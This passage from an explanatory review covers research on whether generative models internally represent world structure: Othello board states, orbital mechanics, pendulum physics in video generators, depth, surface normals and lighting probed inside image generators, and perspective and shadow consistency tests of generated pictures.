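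Othello-GPT also passes the intervention test. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is. Researchers could control its predicted moves by adding simple patterns to the activity that represents the board. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

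Even so, these models may represent the board less completely than they seem to. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tuned Othello models to report the whole board. Often the reported board was wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. In the researchers' words, the models had recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves, which was all their training had required.

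In their main experiment, they trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them.

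The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This is strong evidence that a network can predict well without knowing the underlying law, but weaker evidence that the network learned no general rule. Kepler predicted orbits from the geometry of ellipses before Newton explained them with forces, and Kepler's rules apply to planets he never saw.

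*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) suggests that a network's design determines which kind of rule it learns. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network initially treated as unrelated, even when they were adjacent. The newer work built in smoothness and varied how much of the past orbit the network received. Given a long stretch, the network learned a model based on the shape of the path, apparently because a long history makes it easy to fit a curve instead of learning the mechanics. Given only a short stretch, it learned a model based on forces.

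### Motion inside and outside the training range

The Othello and orbit tests used sequences of symbols. Kang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on video generators, using a simulator whose exact laws they knew. Their models learned from up to 3 million short videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The models then had to continue a new video from its first three frames, which were enough to work out the speed.

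For rolling balls within the training range of sizes and speeds, the best model's average speed error was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the true videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

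Some of the failures look like imitation of the nearest example. One model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled one of the two groups. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the groups, the model mostly got the speeds in between right. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, perhaps because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match.

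Models handled new combinations of familiar objects much better. In a separate simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten for testing. After training on six combinations, human judges rated 67% of the generated test videos as physically wrong. That fell to 18% after training on 30 combinations and 10% after 60. A model that had only stored whole scenes couldn't have done this. Variety in the training data seems to matter more here than quantity.

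Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling up isn't enough for a video generator to discover physical laws, but their models had seen only coloured shapes in a simulator. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six large video generators already trained on ordinary video and tuned each on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective measured only how closely the output matched the videos and included no law of motion.

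The law in question is subtle. The period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing over and back, is almost constant for small swings but grows with larger ones, approximately as

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period for tiny swings and θ is the largest angle, in radians. Between 10 and 60 degrees, the period grows by 7.1%. Large swings were rare in the training videos, and the effect made up only 0.74% of the motion, measured by squared displacement. Five of the six generators nevertheless reproduced it when they received two seconds of a swing to continue.

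Some generators also worked outside the training range. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. Wan, the best generator, was tested on lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. The lengths implied by the periods of its swings had a median error of at most 6.3%, whereas copying the nearest training lamp would have given an error of at least 14%. Wan also made a lamp in a photograph of a real room swing with the right timing.

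Broad earlier training appears to explain much of the difference from the 2024 results. Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the lamp videos. These models fitted the videos more closely than Wan did and also learned that the period lengthens. But they extrapolated to new lengths less than half the time, and they merged three lamps into one in the middle of the scene, where every training lamp had been. It is unclear how new the test scenes were to the large generators, which had probably trained on many videos of swinging objects.

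Hunyuan, the second most accurate generator, left the lamp motionless in the air when the input was a single frame of it starting from rest at 60 degrees. When the input was two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same position, Hunyuan continued the swing correctly. It had learned how a pendulum moves but couldn't infer from one frame that the lamp was about to fall. The generators also handled brief events poorly. In their videos of a rocking block hitting the floor, the block lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost at impact.

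### What "only reproduces" can mean

Most of what large image generators make is not copied from their training data. They do reproduce a small number of training pictures, mostly ones with many duplicates in the data. The weaker claim that generators recombine fragments of training pictures is close to true for small convolutional networks, but nobody has shown that it explains the output of large generators with attention.

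The version of the copying claim most worth arguing about is that the regularities a model learns hold near its training data and fail elsewhere. Kang and colleagues' results with rolling balls fit this claim, but Wan's results with lamps mostly don't. Whether it is true seems to depend on how varied the training data is and whether a shortcut would have worked as well as the rule. The same model can fit the claim for one regularity and not for another, so anyone who makes it should say which rule they mean and how far from the training data they are testing it.

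Bad outputs alone don't show that a model has failed to learn a rule. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) notes that even the best video generators frequently break physical laws. Yet in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) could tell possible from impossible events about 81% of the time by reading the internal activity of one such generator.

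## Do image generators represent depth, surfaces and light internally?

Researchers have looked for depth, surface normals and light inside image generators by reading their internal activity, much as Esmati and colleagues did with a video generator. However, the tool used to read this activity may supply some of the information itself, and the generator may not use the information its activity does contain.

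### Reading depth with a linear probe

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for depth inside an early version of Stable Diffusion, which had learned from pictures and captions without any depth maps. They worked as follows:

1. They generated 1,000 pictures from different captions, in 15 steps each, and kept 617. They dropped distorted pictures and flat artwork, among others.
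2. MiDaS, a separate model that estimates depth from photographs, made a depth map of each finished picture. These maps served as the correct answers.
3. The researchers recorded the activity of one layer of Stable Diffusion at one step. In several layers this is a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position.
4. The probe multiplied each of the 1,280 numbers by a weight and added up the results to get a depth for that position.
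5. A training program adjusted the weights on 246 of the pictures to bring the probe's depths close to those from MiDaS. The researchers then tested the probe on the other 371.

As a formula, the probe is

depth = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀a₁₂₈₀

where the a's are the activity at one position and the w's are the weights, which stay the same across all positions and pictures. A probe this simple can't work out depth from outlines and textures by itself. If it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the work already.

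By the last step, the average error was 0.47 on the relative scale that MiDaS uses. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a probe can predict depth even if the network doesn't represent it. The ground at the bottom of a photograph is usually close to the camera, so a probe that used only height in the frame would get some depths right. A more complicated probe could also learn to estimate depth during its own training, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network.

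Chen and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random settings, and the probe's lowest error was 0.95. They also probed the part of Stable Diffusion that converts between pictures and their compressed encodings, where the error was 0.84 even once the picture was complete. So a simple function couldn't read depth well from the compressed picture, which is roughly what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's tests require of a network's input and output.

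Depth appeared early: the probe's error fell quickly over the first five of the 15 steps and then levelled off. At step 5 the picture is still so noisy that a person can make out very little. For one picture of a hotel room, the probe recovered the layout by step 5, while MiDaS couldn't produce a depth map from the half-finished picture until step 11.

### Changing the depth to see what happens

None of this proves that Stable Diffusion uses the depth information. A wall thermometer and a thermostat both contain information about the temperature, but you can tell which one controls the heating only by interfering with them. Pushing the thermometer's needle doesn't affect the heating, while warming the thermostat's sensor turns the heating off.

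Chen and colleagues shifted the depth map of each 512-pixel-wide test picture by 90 to 120 pixels, both horizontally and vertically. They then regenerated the picture from the same caption and starting noise. During the first three steps, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output matched the shifted map, and they left the later steps alone.

The new pictures tended to follow the shifted maps. Their depth differed from the shifted maps by a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. The researchers also had a probe that separated the main object from its background. They changed the activity that this probe read and so moved a motorbike across a scene from one picture to the next.

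This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion's internal depth affects what it draws. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from depth itself, because shifting a depth map also shifts the outlines of everything in it. In a smaller experiment that tested distance more directly, the researchers inserted a second object into the internal depth map and gradually moved it further away, and the object receded in the pictures too. They tried this on only a few examples because they had to edit each map by hand. They also shrank the object in the map as it receded, so its smaller size in the pictures isn't independent evidence of perspective.

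### Recovering surfaces and paint

Chen and colleagues left lighting to future work. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) examined more properties of the scene in *Generative Models*, using a method called Intrinsic LoRA. They made small changes to several image generators so that each would produce a map of depth, surface normals, albedo or shading instead of an ordinary picture.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of adjusting a network. A layer multiplies its input a by a large table of settings W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin tables, so the output becomes

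o = Wa + W₁W₂a

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while thin tables two numbers wide contain 2,000 each, or 4,000 in total. Tables this thin added 0.04% to the number of settings in Stable Diffusion, and the adapted model still produced good maps of surface normals.

It also needed few examples. Recognisable normals appeared after training on 250 labelled images, and the best results came with 4,000. On real photographs, the normals predicted by the 4,000-image version differed from the true ones by an average angle of 20.3°, compared with 18.9° for Omnidata-v2, a specialist model trained on more than 12 million labelled examples. Omnidata-v2 had also produced the labels for the 4,000 images.

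The same training on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random settings gave poor results, so the small tables can't have learned the whole task alone. A linear probe with 4,000 examples had an error of 28.5°. Du and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across many layers, so a probe that reads one layer at a time misses much of it.

The method failed on StyleGAN-XL, a generator trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Its depth and normals showed only rough shapes, and its albedo and shading were unusable. The pictures it generated were also poor. Among models trained on faces, and among successive versions of Stable Diffusion, those that made better pictures tended to give better maps. But a network doesn't seem to need to learn to generate images to give useful maps. DINOv2, which learns from images without generating any, had an error of 19.7° in surface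 normals when a similar method was applied to it.

Albedo and shading are the hardest to check because few photographs come with true values for either. Du and colleagues compared their maps with another model's estimates, so a good score means agreement with those estimates. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) offers a more direct check. It describes separate searches inside StyleGAN for settings that make it output albedo and settings that make it output shading. Although neither search required the two maps to fit together, multiplying them came close to reproducing the original picture, as the formula for matte surfaces predicts. The result was closer than the one from a model designed to separate albedo from shading.

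Du and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how generators use this information when they make pictures. They modified the generators to output maps, but didn't test whether changing a generator's internal representation of a surface's albedo would change that surface's colour in the picture.

### Switching on the lamps

A year earlier, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on light in *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, using a version of StyleGAN trained on photographs of bedrooms. StyleGAN turns random numbers, rather than text instructions, into a picture in a single pass, and 5,120 internal channels influence how the picture looks.

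The researchers generated 12 bedrooms and picked one in which a lamp lit up part of a wall. They marked the patch of light on the wall, leaving out the lamp. Then they set each channel to zero in turn, regenerated the picture and measured how much the marked patch changed. The channel with the largest effect worked as a brightness control for lamps. Turning it up in other generated bedrooms made the lamps brighter and lit their surroundings realistically.

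The channel also worked in rooms the researchers hadn't marked, and it changed both the lamp and the light the lamp cast. These results matter more than its effect on the marked patch, which proves little because the researchers chose the channel for that effect. Nobody had labelled the training photographs as lit or unlit. With the same search, the researchers found a separate channel for light from windows, so the network to some extent separates two sources that both make a room brighter.

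Turning down the channel often left an unrealistic dark patch over the lamp. It also affected every lamp in the room, unless the researchers restricted the change to one part of the picture. A brightness control doesn't require the network to calculate where light goes, because a rule such as "brighten the wall near a glowing lampshade" might give much the same pictures. Other highly ranked channels affected the colour and angle of the light, but Cui and colleagues didn't measure whether shadows moved to match.

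A second model, trained on the edited bedroom pictures, relit real photographs. It could brighten traffic lights and fires, and it also lit up a cat, although its training pictures showed only lamps in bedrooms.

### Vision Banana

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) reported much stronger results in April in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They continued training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original kind of data mixed with a small share of other tasks, including drawing depth maps and surface normals and colouring in particular objects. They called the resulting model Vision Banana.

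Vision Banana gives all its answers as pictures. For depth, it colours each point according to its distance from the camera in metres. The researchers first convert the distance d to a number between 0 and 1:

u = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

The value of u is about 0.17 for a point 1 metre away, 0.75 at 10 metres and 0.94 at 30 metres. Nearby distances therefore take up most of the range, which makes sense because small differences matter more there. Each value of u has its own colour on a path from black to white through other colours. Reversing the calculation turns the colours of the finished picture back into metres.

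The main measure of depth accuracy, δ₁, is the share of points for which

max(predicted/true, true/predicted) < 1.25

If a wall is 4 metres away, any answer between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct. Vision Banana's average across four collections of photographs was 0.929, compared with 0.918 for Depth Anything 3, a leading specialist system:

| Photographs | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
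| NYUv2 (indoor) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE Indoor | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Each system scored higher on two collections, and Vision Banana's lead in the average comes mostly from DIODE Indoor. Gabeur and colleagues also tested Vision Banana on two collections for which they had no Depth Anything 3 results. It averaged 0.882 over all six, while UniK3D, the best specialist with a score on each, averaged 0.823. On nuScenes, another set of street scenes, Vision Banana scored only 0.643, compared with 0.840 for UniK3D. So the generator matches good specialists overall but isn't the best choice for every kind of scene.

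For surface normals, the average error over four collections was 18.9°, compared with 19.6° for the specialist Lotus-2. An error of 19° would make a level floor look like a steep ramp, but the average includes some very large mistakes, and the median error in the indoor photographs was about 9°. Lotus-2 was slightly better on the one outdoor collection, which was part of its training data.

All of Vision Banana's depth examples came from computer-rendered scenes, and the researchers left out the training images of every collection they tested on. To succeed on real photographs, it therefore had to apply what it had learned from rendered scenes. It also received no information about the camera's lens, which some of the specialist models need. The extra training did little harm to its ability to generate and edit images. In comparisons with Nano Banana Pro, people preferred Vision Banana's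 output 53.5% of the time for new pictures and 47.8% of the time for edits.

### Did the extra training teach the skill?

Vision Banana learned from depth maps, so its scores might reflect that training more than anything Nano Banana Pro had already learned. Du and colleagues raised the same concern about earlier work that retrained whole generators to estimate depth.

Gabeur and colleagues reply that the extra training only taught the model how to present its answers. They argue that so little data could hardly have taught it to match specialist models on depth, surface normals and several other tasks, so the generator must already have had suitable representations. They also cite earlier work in which untuned generators drew pictures resembling depth maps, though the format was too imprecise to score well.

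This is plausible but hard to check from outside. A very small share of a long training run can still be a lot of images, and Google hasn't released the model or the data. In November, two separate teams tried the approach on generators that anyone can download.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Open Vision Banana*, used Qwen-Image-2.1, trained a LoRA adapter on about 1.1 million examples and encoded depth with the same formula. Their final model scored 0.497 on NYUv2, far below Vision Banana's 0.948, but most of the error was in the overall scale of each scene. Suppose a chair is 2 metres away and the wall behind it 4 metres, and the model puts them at 3 and 6. The proportions are right, but δ₁ counts both distances as failures. When Lin and colleagues multiplied all the predicted distances in each picture by a single number, calculated from the true depths, the score rose to 0.926. On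 ETH3D, the same correction raised it from 0.225 to 0.974.

The corrected score on NYUv2 stayed between 0.89 and 0.93 throughout training, while the uncorrected one moved between 0.11 and 0.50. The scale also depended on chance, since an earlier version of the model could give the same photograph a different scale each time it started from different noise. Combining the answers from ten tries raised the uncorrected score from 0.348 to 0.516.

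The colour code causes part of the problem. A change of scale shifts the colours of the whole picture slightly, which adds little to the training error but changes every distance. More fundamentally, a picture's geometry alone doesn't determine its scale, since a photograph of a doll's house can look just like a photograph of a real one. To estimate distances in metres, a model also needs information about how large things usually are. Picking one plausible scale at random is therefore not unreasonable, although Vision Banana's results show that a model can do much better.

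Lin and colleagues' results don't settle whether the shape was there before the extra training, because the model they started from had learned from depth maps in earlier stages. They also tested the original Qwen-Image-2.1, which scored 0.072 on NYUv2, but only without the correction for scale. The original model may have got the shape right and the scale or colour code wrong, or it may have got the shape wrong too.

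*Open Vision Banana V* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026) retrained two sizes of FLUX.2 on 2.1 million pairs of images. The retrained models predict relative depth, and the scoring corrects each picture for scale and an overall shift. On NYUv2, both models got about 97.5% of points within the 25% margin, close to the 98.0% of the best specialist. These scores can't be compared directly with Vision Banana's, which is for distances in metres, a harder task. For surface normals, the error was about 19.9°, against 17.8° for Vision Banana on the same photographs.

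Some of Jadon and colleagues' comparisons support Gabeur's reply. They list two methods that use Qwen-Image-Edit, a related generator, without changing its settings. After a correction for how its colours matched the three directions, the errors on normals were 20.2° and 20.5°, almost as good as those of the retrained FLUX.2 models. Nano Banana Pro was also fairly capable before it became Vision Banana, at least at finding objects. On a test of outlining the object that a question refers to, it scored 70.2 without extra training, while Vision Banana scored 79.3 with help from a language model that rephrased the questions. The smaller FLUX.2 model scored only 18.5 before retraining, so generators differ a lot in how well they do this task without extra training.

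Other results suggest that the extra training does more than teach a format. Jadon and colleagues tested how well the internal activity of two FLUX.2 models could be used to match the same physical point in two photographs of a scene. Retraining improved these internal representations, raising the smaller model's score from 27.6 to 40.7 and the larger model's from 25.6 to 30.5.

The evidence suggests that good generators have much of the information about shape before any training on depth maps, and that this extra training then refines it. Distances in metres seem to depend more on the extra training, or on something about Nano Banana Pro that outsiders can't examine. A direct test would be to give an untrained copy of the same network the same extra training. Du and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion and the copy failed, but their adapter and data were tiny. Repeating the test with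 a million examples would be more informative.

### Three-dimensional information in video models

Models should learn more about space from video than from single pictures, because nearby things shift more than distant ones as the camera moves. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several video models without changing their settings. They gave each model a real video and recorded its internal activity for four frames. A probe then used this activity to predict the position of every visible point in a single three-dimensional space, along with depth and the camera's movements.

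The probe was a small neural network with four main blocks, so it could do some of the work itself. To find out how much, the researchers gave the same probe activity from DINOv2, which processed each frame separately. Anything that required combining frames then had to come from the probe. For a comparison at the other end, they used Fast3R, a model trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. The table shows the average error in the positions of points, relative to the size of the scene and multiplied by 10:

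| Source of the activity | Single objects | Large scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 2.814 |
| CogVideoX (video generator) | 0.485 | 1.748 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (video generator) | 0.391 | 1.306 |
| Wan2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.284 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R (trained on 3D data) | 0.262 | 1.379 |

Wan, which also did well with the swinging lamps, came close to Fast3R on single objects and beat it on large scenes. The second comparison is fairer to Wan, because Fast3R had trained on the single-object collection but not on the large scenes. DINOv2 did about as well as some of the video models on depth alone but fell behind at fitting several views into one space, an ability that training on video seems to add.

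Bigger models didn't always do better. The error fell by 23% from a small version of Wan to the large one, but rose slightly from a small CogVideoX to a larger one. Huang and colleagues suspect that Wan's additional training data explains the difference. The information was easiest to read in the middle layers, and the researchers suggest that the late layers specialise in producing the colours of each frame.

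*Geometry Forcing* (2025), by contrast, found that video generators trained only on raw video often fail to form useful representations of geometry, and that the scene could not be meaningfully reconstructed from the activity of one such model. Training the generator to match the internal activity of a specialist 3D model fixed this. The two findings are compatible, since Huang and colleagues also saw large differences between generators. Their study included no interventions, so it can't show whether Wan relies on its three-dimensional information when it makes a video.

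### Which kind of understanding is this?

This evidence mostly concerns the first of the four meanings of "understand", an internal variable that drives the output. The case is fairly strong for depth. Researchers can use probes to read depth from the model's internal activity, the controls rule out the simplest alternative explanations, and changing the internal representation of depth changes the picture. However, the full set of tests comes from an early version of Stable Diffusion, and researchers have mostly studied newer generators through extra training or by reading their activity.

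There is less evidence about light. Cui and colleagues found a working control for lamps, but in a generator that makes only bedrooms. Albedo and shading can be recovered from several generators, but nobody in these studies changed them inside the network to see whether a scene's paint or lighting changed accordingly. The most telling test would be to change the network's internal representation of the light's direction and see whether the shadows moved to match, but nobody did this either. Measuring the direction of light in finished pictures can't replace that test, because some other mechanism could produce a consistent picture.

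Vision Banana also provides evidence of competence on new cases, since it learned depth from rendered scenes and then estimated it well in real photographs. But estimating depth is different from using it to draw a picture. In *Towards Spatially Consistent Image Generation*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had Stable Diffusion produce pictures together with maps of their depth and objects, and the pictures became more spatially consistent. The ordinary version therefore either has a depth representation that isn't accurate enough or doesn't make full use of it.

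None of these experiments tests for experience, and they provide little evidence about reference. Vision Banana learned to estimate distances in metres from the distances recorded in rendered scenes, and it can't measure real distances to check its estimates. If the recorded distances had all been twice as large, it would probably have learned to give doubled distances for real photographs too. Its answers may still look like a connection to the world because people can check them. Gabeur and colleagues checked one using a phone photograph taken near the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto. The model put a point 13.71 metres away, and Google Maps gave 12.87.

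## Do generated images obey the rules of light and perspective?

Gabeur and colleagues could check Vision Banana's estimate of a distance in Kyoto against a map. Most generated pictures show places that don't exist, so they can't be checked this way. They can still contain errors, because geometry limits which lines and shadows can appear together in a photograph. Anyone can look for these errors with a ruler, without knowing how the generator works.

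### Where the lines should meet

A simple camera shrinks things in proportion to their distance. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it appears in the picture at

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

where f is the camera's focal length. Suppose f is 1 and the camera looks along a railway track whose rails are 1.4 metres apart. In the picture, the rails are 0.7 apart where they are 2 metres away, 0.14 apart at 10 metres and 0.014 apart at 100 metres. They close in on a single point, called the vanishing point.

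All lines parallel to the rails converge in the image at the same point. As a line with direction (a, b, c) recedes, its image approaches (fa/c, fb/c), which depends only on the direction and not on where the line starts. The edge of a station platform therefore shares the rails' vanishing point, although it is higher up. Lines that run in other directions across a level floor have other vanishing points, but these all lie on one straight line, the horizon. The vanishing points of the edges of a level table in the same room must also lie on the horizon.

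Shadows follow a similar rule. Light travels straight, so a line from a point on a shadow through the point that casts it leads to the light. Straight lines in the scene stay straight in the picture, so if you draw these lines for the corners of a box and for other objects, they should all cross where the light is, which may be beyond the picture's edge. This works for a desk lamp or the sun, and for shadows on any surface, as long as one light dominates. When the light is behind the camera, the lines meet if you extend them the other way, past the shadow. In a mirror, the lines that join objects to their reflections are at right angles to the mirror, so they are parallel and share a vanishing point.

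Two lines in a picture nearly always cross somewhere, so a test needs at least three. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, used the point v that comes closest to all of them, which is the one that minimises

E(v) = Σᵢ (nᵢ·(v − pᵢ))²

Here pᵢ is any point on line i and nᵢ is an arrow of length one at right angles to that line, so each term is the squared distance from v to one line. Suppose two lines cross at right angles, and a third passes 7 pixels from the crossing at 45 degrees to both. The best point is then 2.5 pixels from each of the first two lines and 3.5 from the third. Distances that small could come from careless drawing or a slightly curved lens. If the third line passed 700 pixels from the crossing, the distances would be a hundred times larger, and the picture would break the rule.

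### DALL·E 2 and its successors

Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting faked images, applied these tests to OpenAI's DALL·E 2. He generated 25 pictures of kitchens with tiled floors. The lines between the tiles met at their vanishing points to within a few pixels, even though the system has no explicit model of space. But the edges of the counter, which should have shared a vanishing point with the tiles, pointed somewhere else. Farid found the same pattern in all 25 kitchens.

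Farid also asked for pictures of three cubes on a sidewalk. The cubes had no shadows in the cloudy pictures and crisp ones in the sunny pictures. The crisp shadows looked fine at first glance, but none of the 25 sunny pictures he analysed was consistent with a single light. The results were worse for mirrors. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection, the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene. Farid suspects that mirrors are rarer in the training data.

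DALL·E 2 thus got small areas right but didn't keep areas far apart in the image consistent with each other. This is roughly what one would expect from a generator that stitches patches together, as in Kamb and Ganguli's theory, although Farid's test can't identify the mechanism.

Farid found something similar with light in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), where he compared the lighting on 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden with that on 50 photographs of real ones. He described the light on each sphere with nine numbers: one for its overall level, three for its main direction and five for finer variation. After he corrected for overall brightness, the typical values for the generated pictures closely followed those for the photographs, with an R² of 0.80, though the generated spheres had somewhat too much light from directly in front and behind.

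He then generated ten gardens with several spheres each and compared five spheres in each picture. The R² was 0.69 for the main direction and 0.65 for the finer variation, which shows that spheres a short distance apart in one garden often had different lighting. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.80, which comes from averages over many pictures, where individual errors tend to cancel.

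Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained three classifiers to tell generated pictures from real ones without using the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only line segments, and the third a map of how each part of the picture was oriented relative to the horizon. The researchers tested them on pictures that an ordinary classifier, which used the pixels, couldn't sort into real and generated.

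Each classifier's score is the chance that it would rate a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across all the tests, the scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. On difficult indoor pictures, the classifier that used line segments scored 0.82, while the ordinary classifier scored 0.51. The generated pictures used for training came from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but the classifiers also worked on pictures from others, including DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

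This shows that generated pictures differed from photographs in their geometry, but not necessarily that they broke its rules. If a generator produced unusually many views straight down a corridor, for instance, a classifier could detect the pattern even if every line was correct. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics about lines and shadows could be used to distinguish generated pictures from photographs better than guessing, though not as well as the full classifiers. They also traced which areas of the pictures the classifiers relied on. In the examples they show, these areas often contain real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different light sources.

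### Have newer generators improved?

Nobody seems to have repeated Farid's counts on the generators of 2026, so it is hard to say how often they break these rules. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows images of buildings from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6.1, and a frame from OpenAI's video generator Sora, in which lines that should be parallel in the scene do not converge on a single vanishing point. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the errors persisted but not how common they were.

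Perspective errors may persist partly because a roof edge that is a couple of degrees off changes few pixels, so it adds little to the training error. Okumura and colleagues trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion with an extra penalty for edges that miss their vanishing point. Given building outlines drawn by a user, the add-on corrected these errors better than the methods they compared it with.

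Newer pictures look right to most people. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), human ratings of perspective in pictures from six generators ranged from 5.56 for Ideogram 2.0 to 8.61 for FLUX.1. But people judging by eye would have missed many of the errors that Farid found by drawing lines.

Generators can also fail to put the light where the prompt specifies. *LGTM* (2026) describes a test in which a generator was prompted for pictures of cats and dogs lit from the left or the right. The shadows were on the correct side only about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Adjusting the generator's starting noise to favour light from one side raised this to between 77% and 79%, without any extra training. The generator could evidently draw light from either side, but the words "left" and "right" had almost no influence on which side the light came from.

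### Painting test spheres into real rooms

A more demanding check is to give a generator a photograph of a real room and see whether it can work out the lighting. Giroux and colleagues, whose grey balls came up earlier, did this with sixteen generators released over about four years. Their photographs came from a collection of 1,015 indoor scenes, each taken under 25 flash directions. Every photograph contains a real grey ball and a chrome one, which record the true lighting. The procedure was as follows:

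1. The researchers removed unsuitable photographs, which left 23,023. They covered both real balls with flat grey discs so that the generators couldn't copy them.
2. Each generator received a photograph and an instruction to paint two matte grey spheres over the discs, with shading that matched the room.
3. A separate program found the painted spheres. The researchers discarded any that were cut off, misshapen or not really shaded.
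4. Another program rendered an artificial sphere and adjusted its material and lighting until it matched the painted one. The final setting gave the direction of the light.
5. The researchers compared this with the true direction, which they had calculated from the position of the highlight on the real, slightly glossy ball.

The angular error is the angle between the two directions. If l₁ and l₂ are arrows of length one that point towards the true light and the painted one, then

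error = arccos(l₁·l₂)

Suppose the three numbers in each arrow measure right, up and towards the camera. The arrow to the true light is (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), and the one implied by the painted sphere is (0.3, 0.4, 0.866). Their dot product is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.612 = 0.962, which gives an error of about 16 degrees. The implied light is too close to the camera's direction, a mistake that turned out to be common.

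The median errors ranged from 11.4° to 34.8°. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better:

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 11.9 | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6.2 | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9.1 | 15.7° |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32.2 | 15.8° |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 3.9 | 16.7° |
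| HiDream | July 2025 | 17.1 | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17.4 | 28.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8.1 | 34.8° |

Google's Nano Banana 2, from February 2026, came close to the two leaders but didn't beat them. Giroux and colleagues infer that companies don't train generators for accurate lighting, and that it emerges to varying degrees as a by-product. They also tried three other wordings of the instruction on four of the models and found no significant change in accuracy.

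Some of the error comes from the measurement. On computer-rendered spheres with known lighting, the fitting program was off by a median of 2.6°. On the real balls, its estimates differed by 9.4° from the directions calculated from the highlights. The researchers treat 9.4° as an upper limit on the method's error, because reflections from nearby surfaces and other complications affect real photographs. The best generators' errors of 11° or 12° are not far above what the method could detect, but errors of at least 25° clearly come from the generators.

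Accuracy also depended on the light's direction. Excluding the three worst models, the median error was about 12° for light from the front or the top, between 20° and 23° for light from the left, the right or the upper corners, and 42° for light from above and behind the scene. The models tended to paint spheres as if the light were nearer the front than it was. For the typical model, the true sideways angle grew by 1.79° for each degree shown on the painted sphere, so when a sphere looked lit from 25° to one side, the light in the room usually came from about 45°.

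The collection has no photographs lit from directly behind or from below, no outdoor scenes, and only one main light per scene. A sphere is also about the simplest object to shade, so a generator that shades one correctly might still get a bicycle wrong.

### Working out the light or matching the surroundings?

A generator could paint a convincing sphere without working out where the light is, using only the nearby colours. For example, it could make the sphere slightly orange if the wall behind it is orange. Researchers call this harmonisation. All sixteen generators were fairly good at it, with median colour errors below the level at which two colours look clearly different. Hunyuan 2.1 was among the best at colour but next to last in light direction, so a generator can match colours well without getting the light direction right.

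The light's direction is harder to get from nearby colours, because the generator has to darken the correct side of the sphere. It might still estimate one direction and use it for the whole picture, which would be wrong in a room where the light is close. If a lamp hangs 2 metres above one sphere and a second sphere is 1 metre to the side, the directions from the two spheres to the lamp differ by about 27°.

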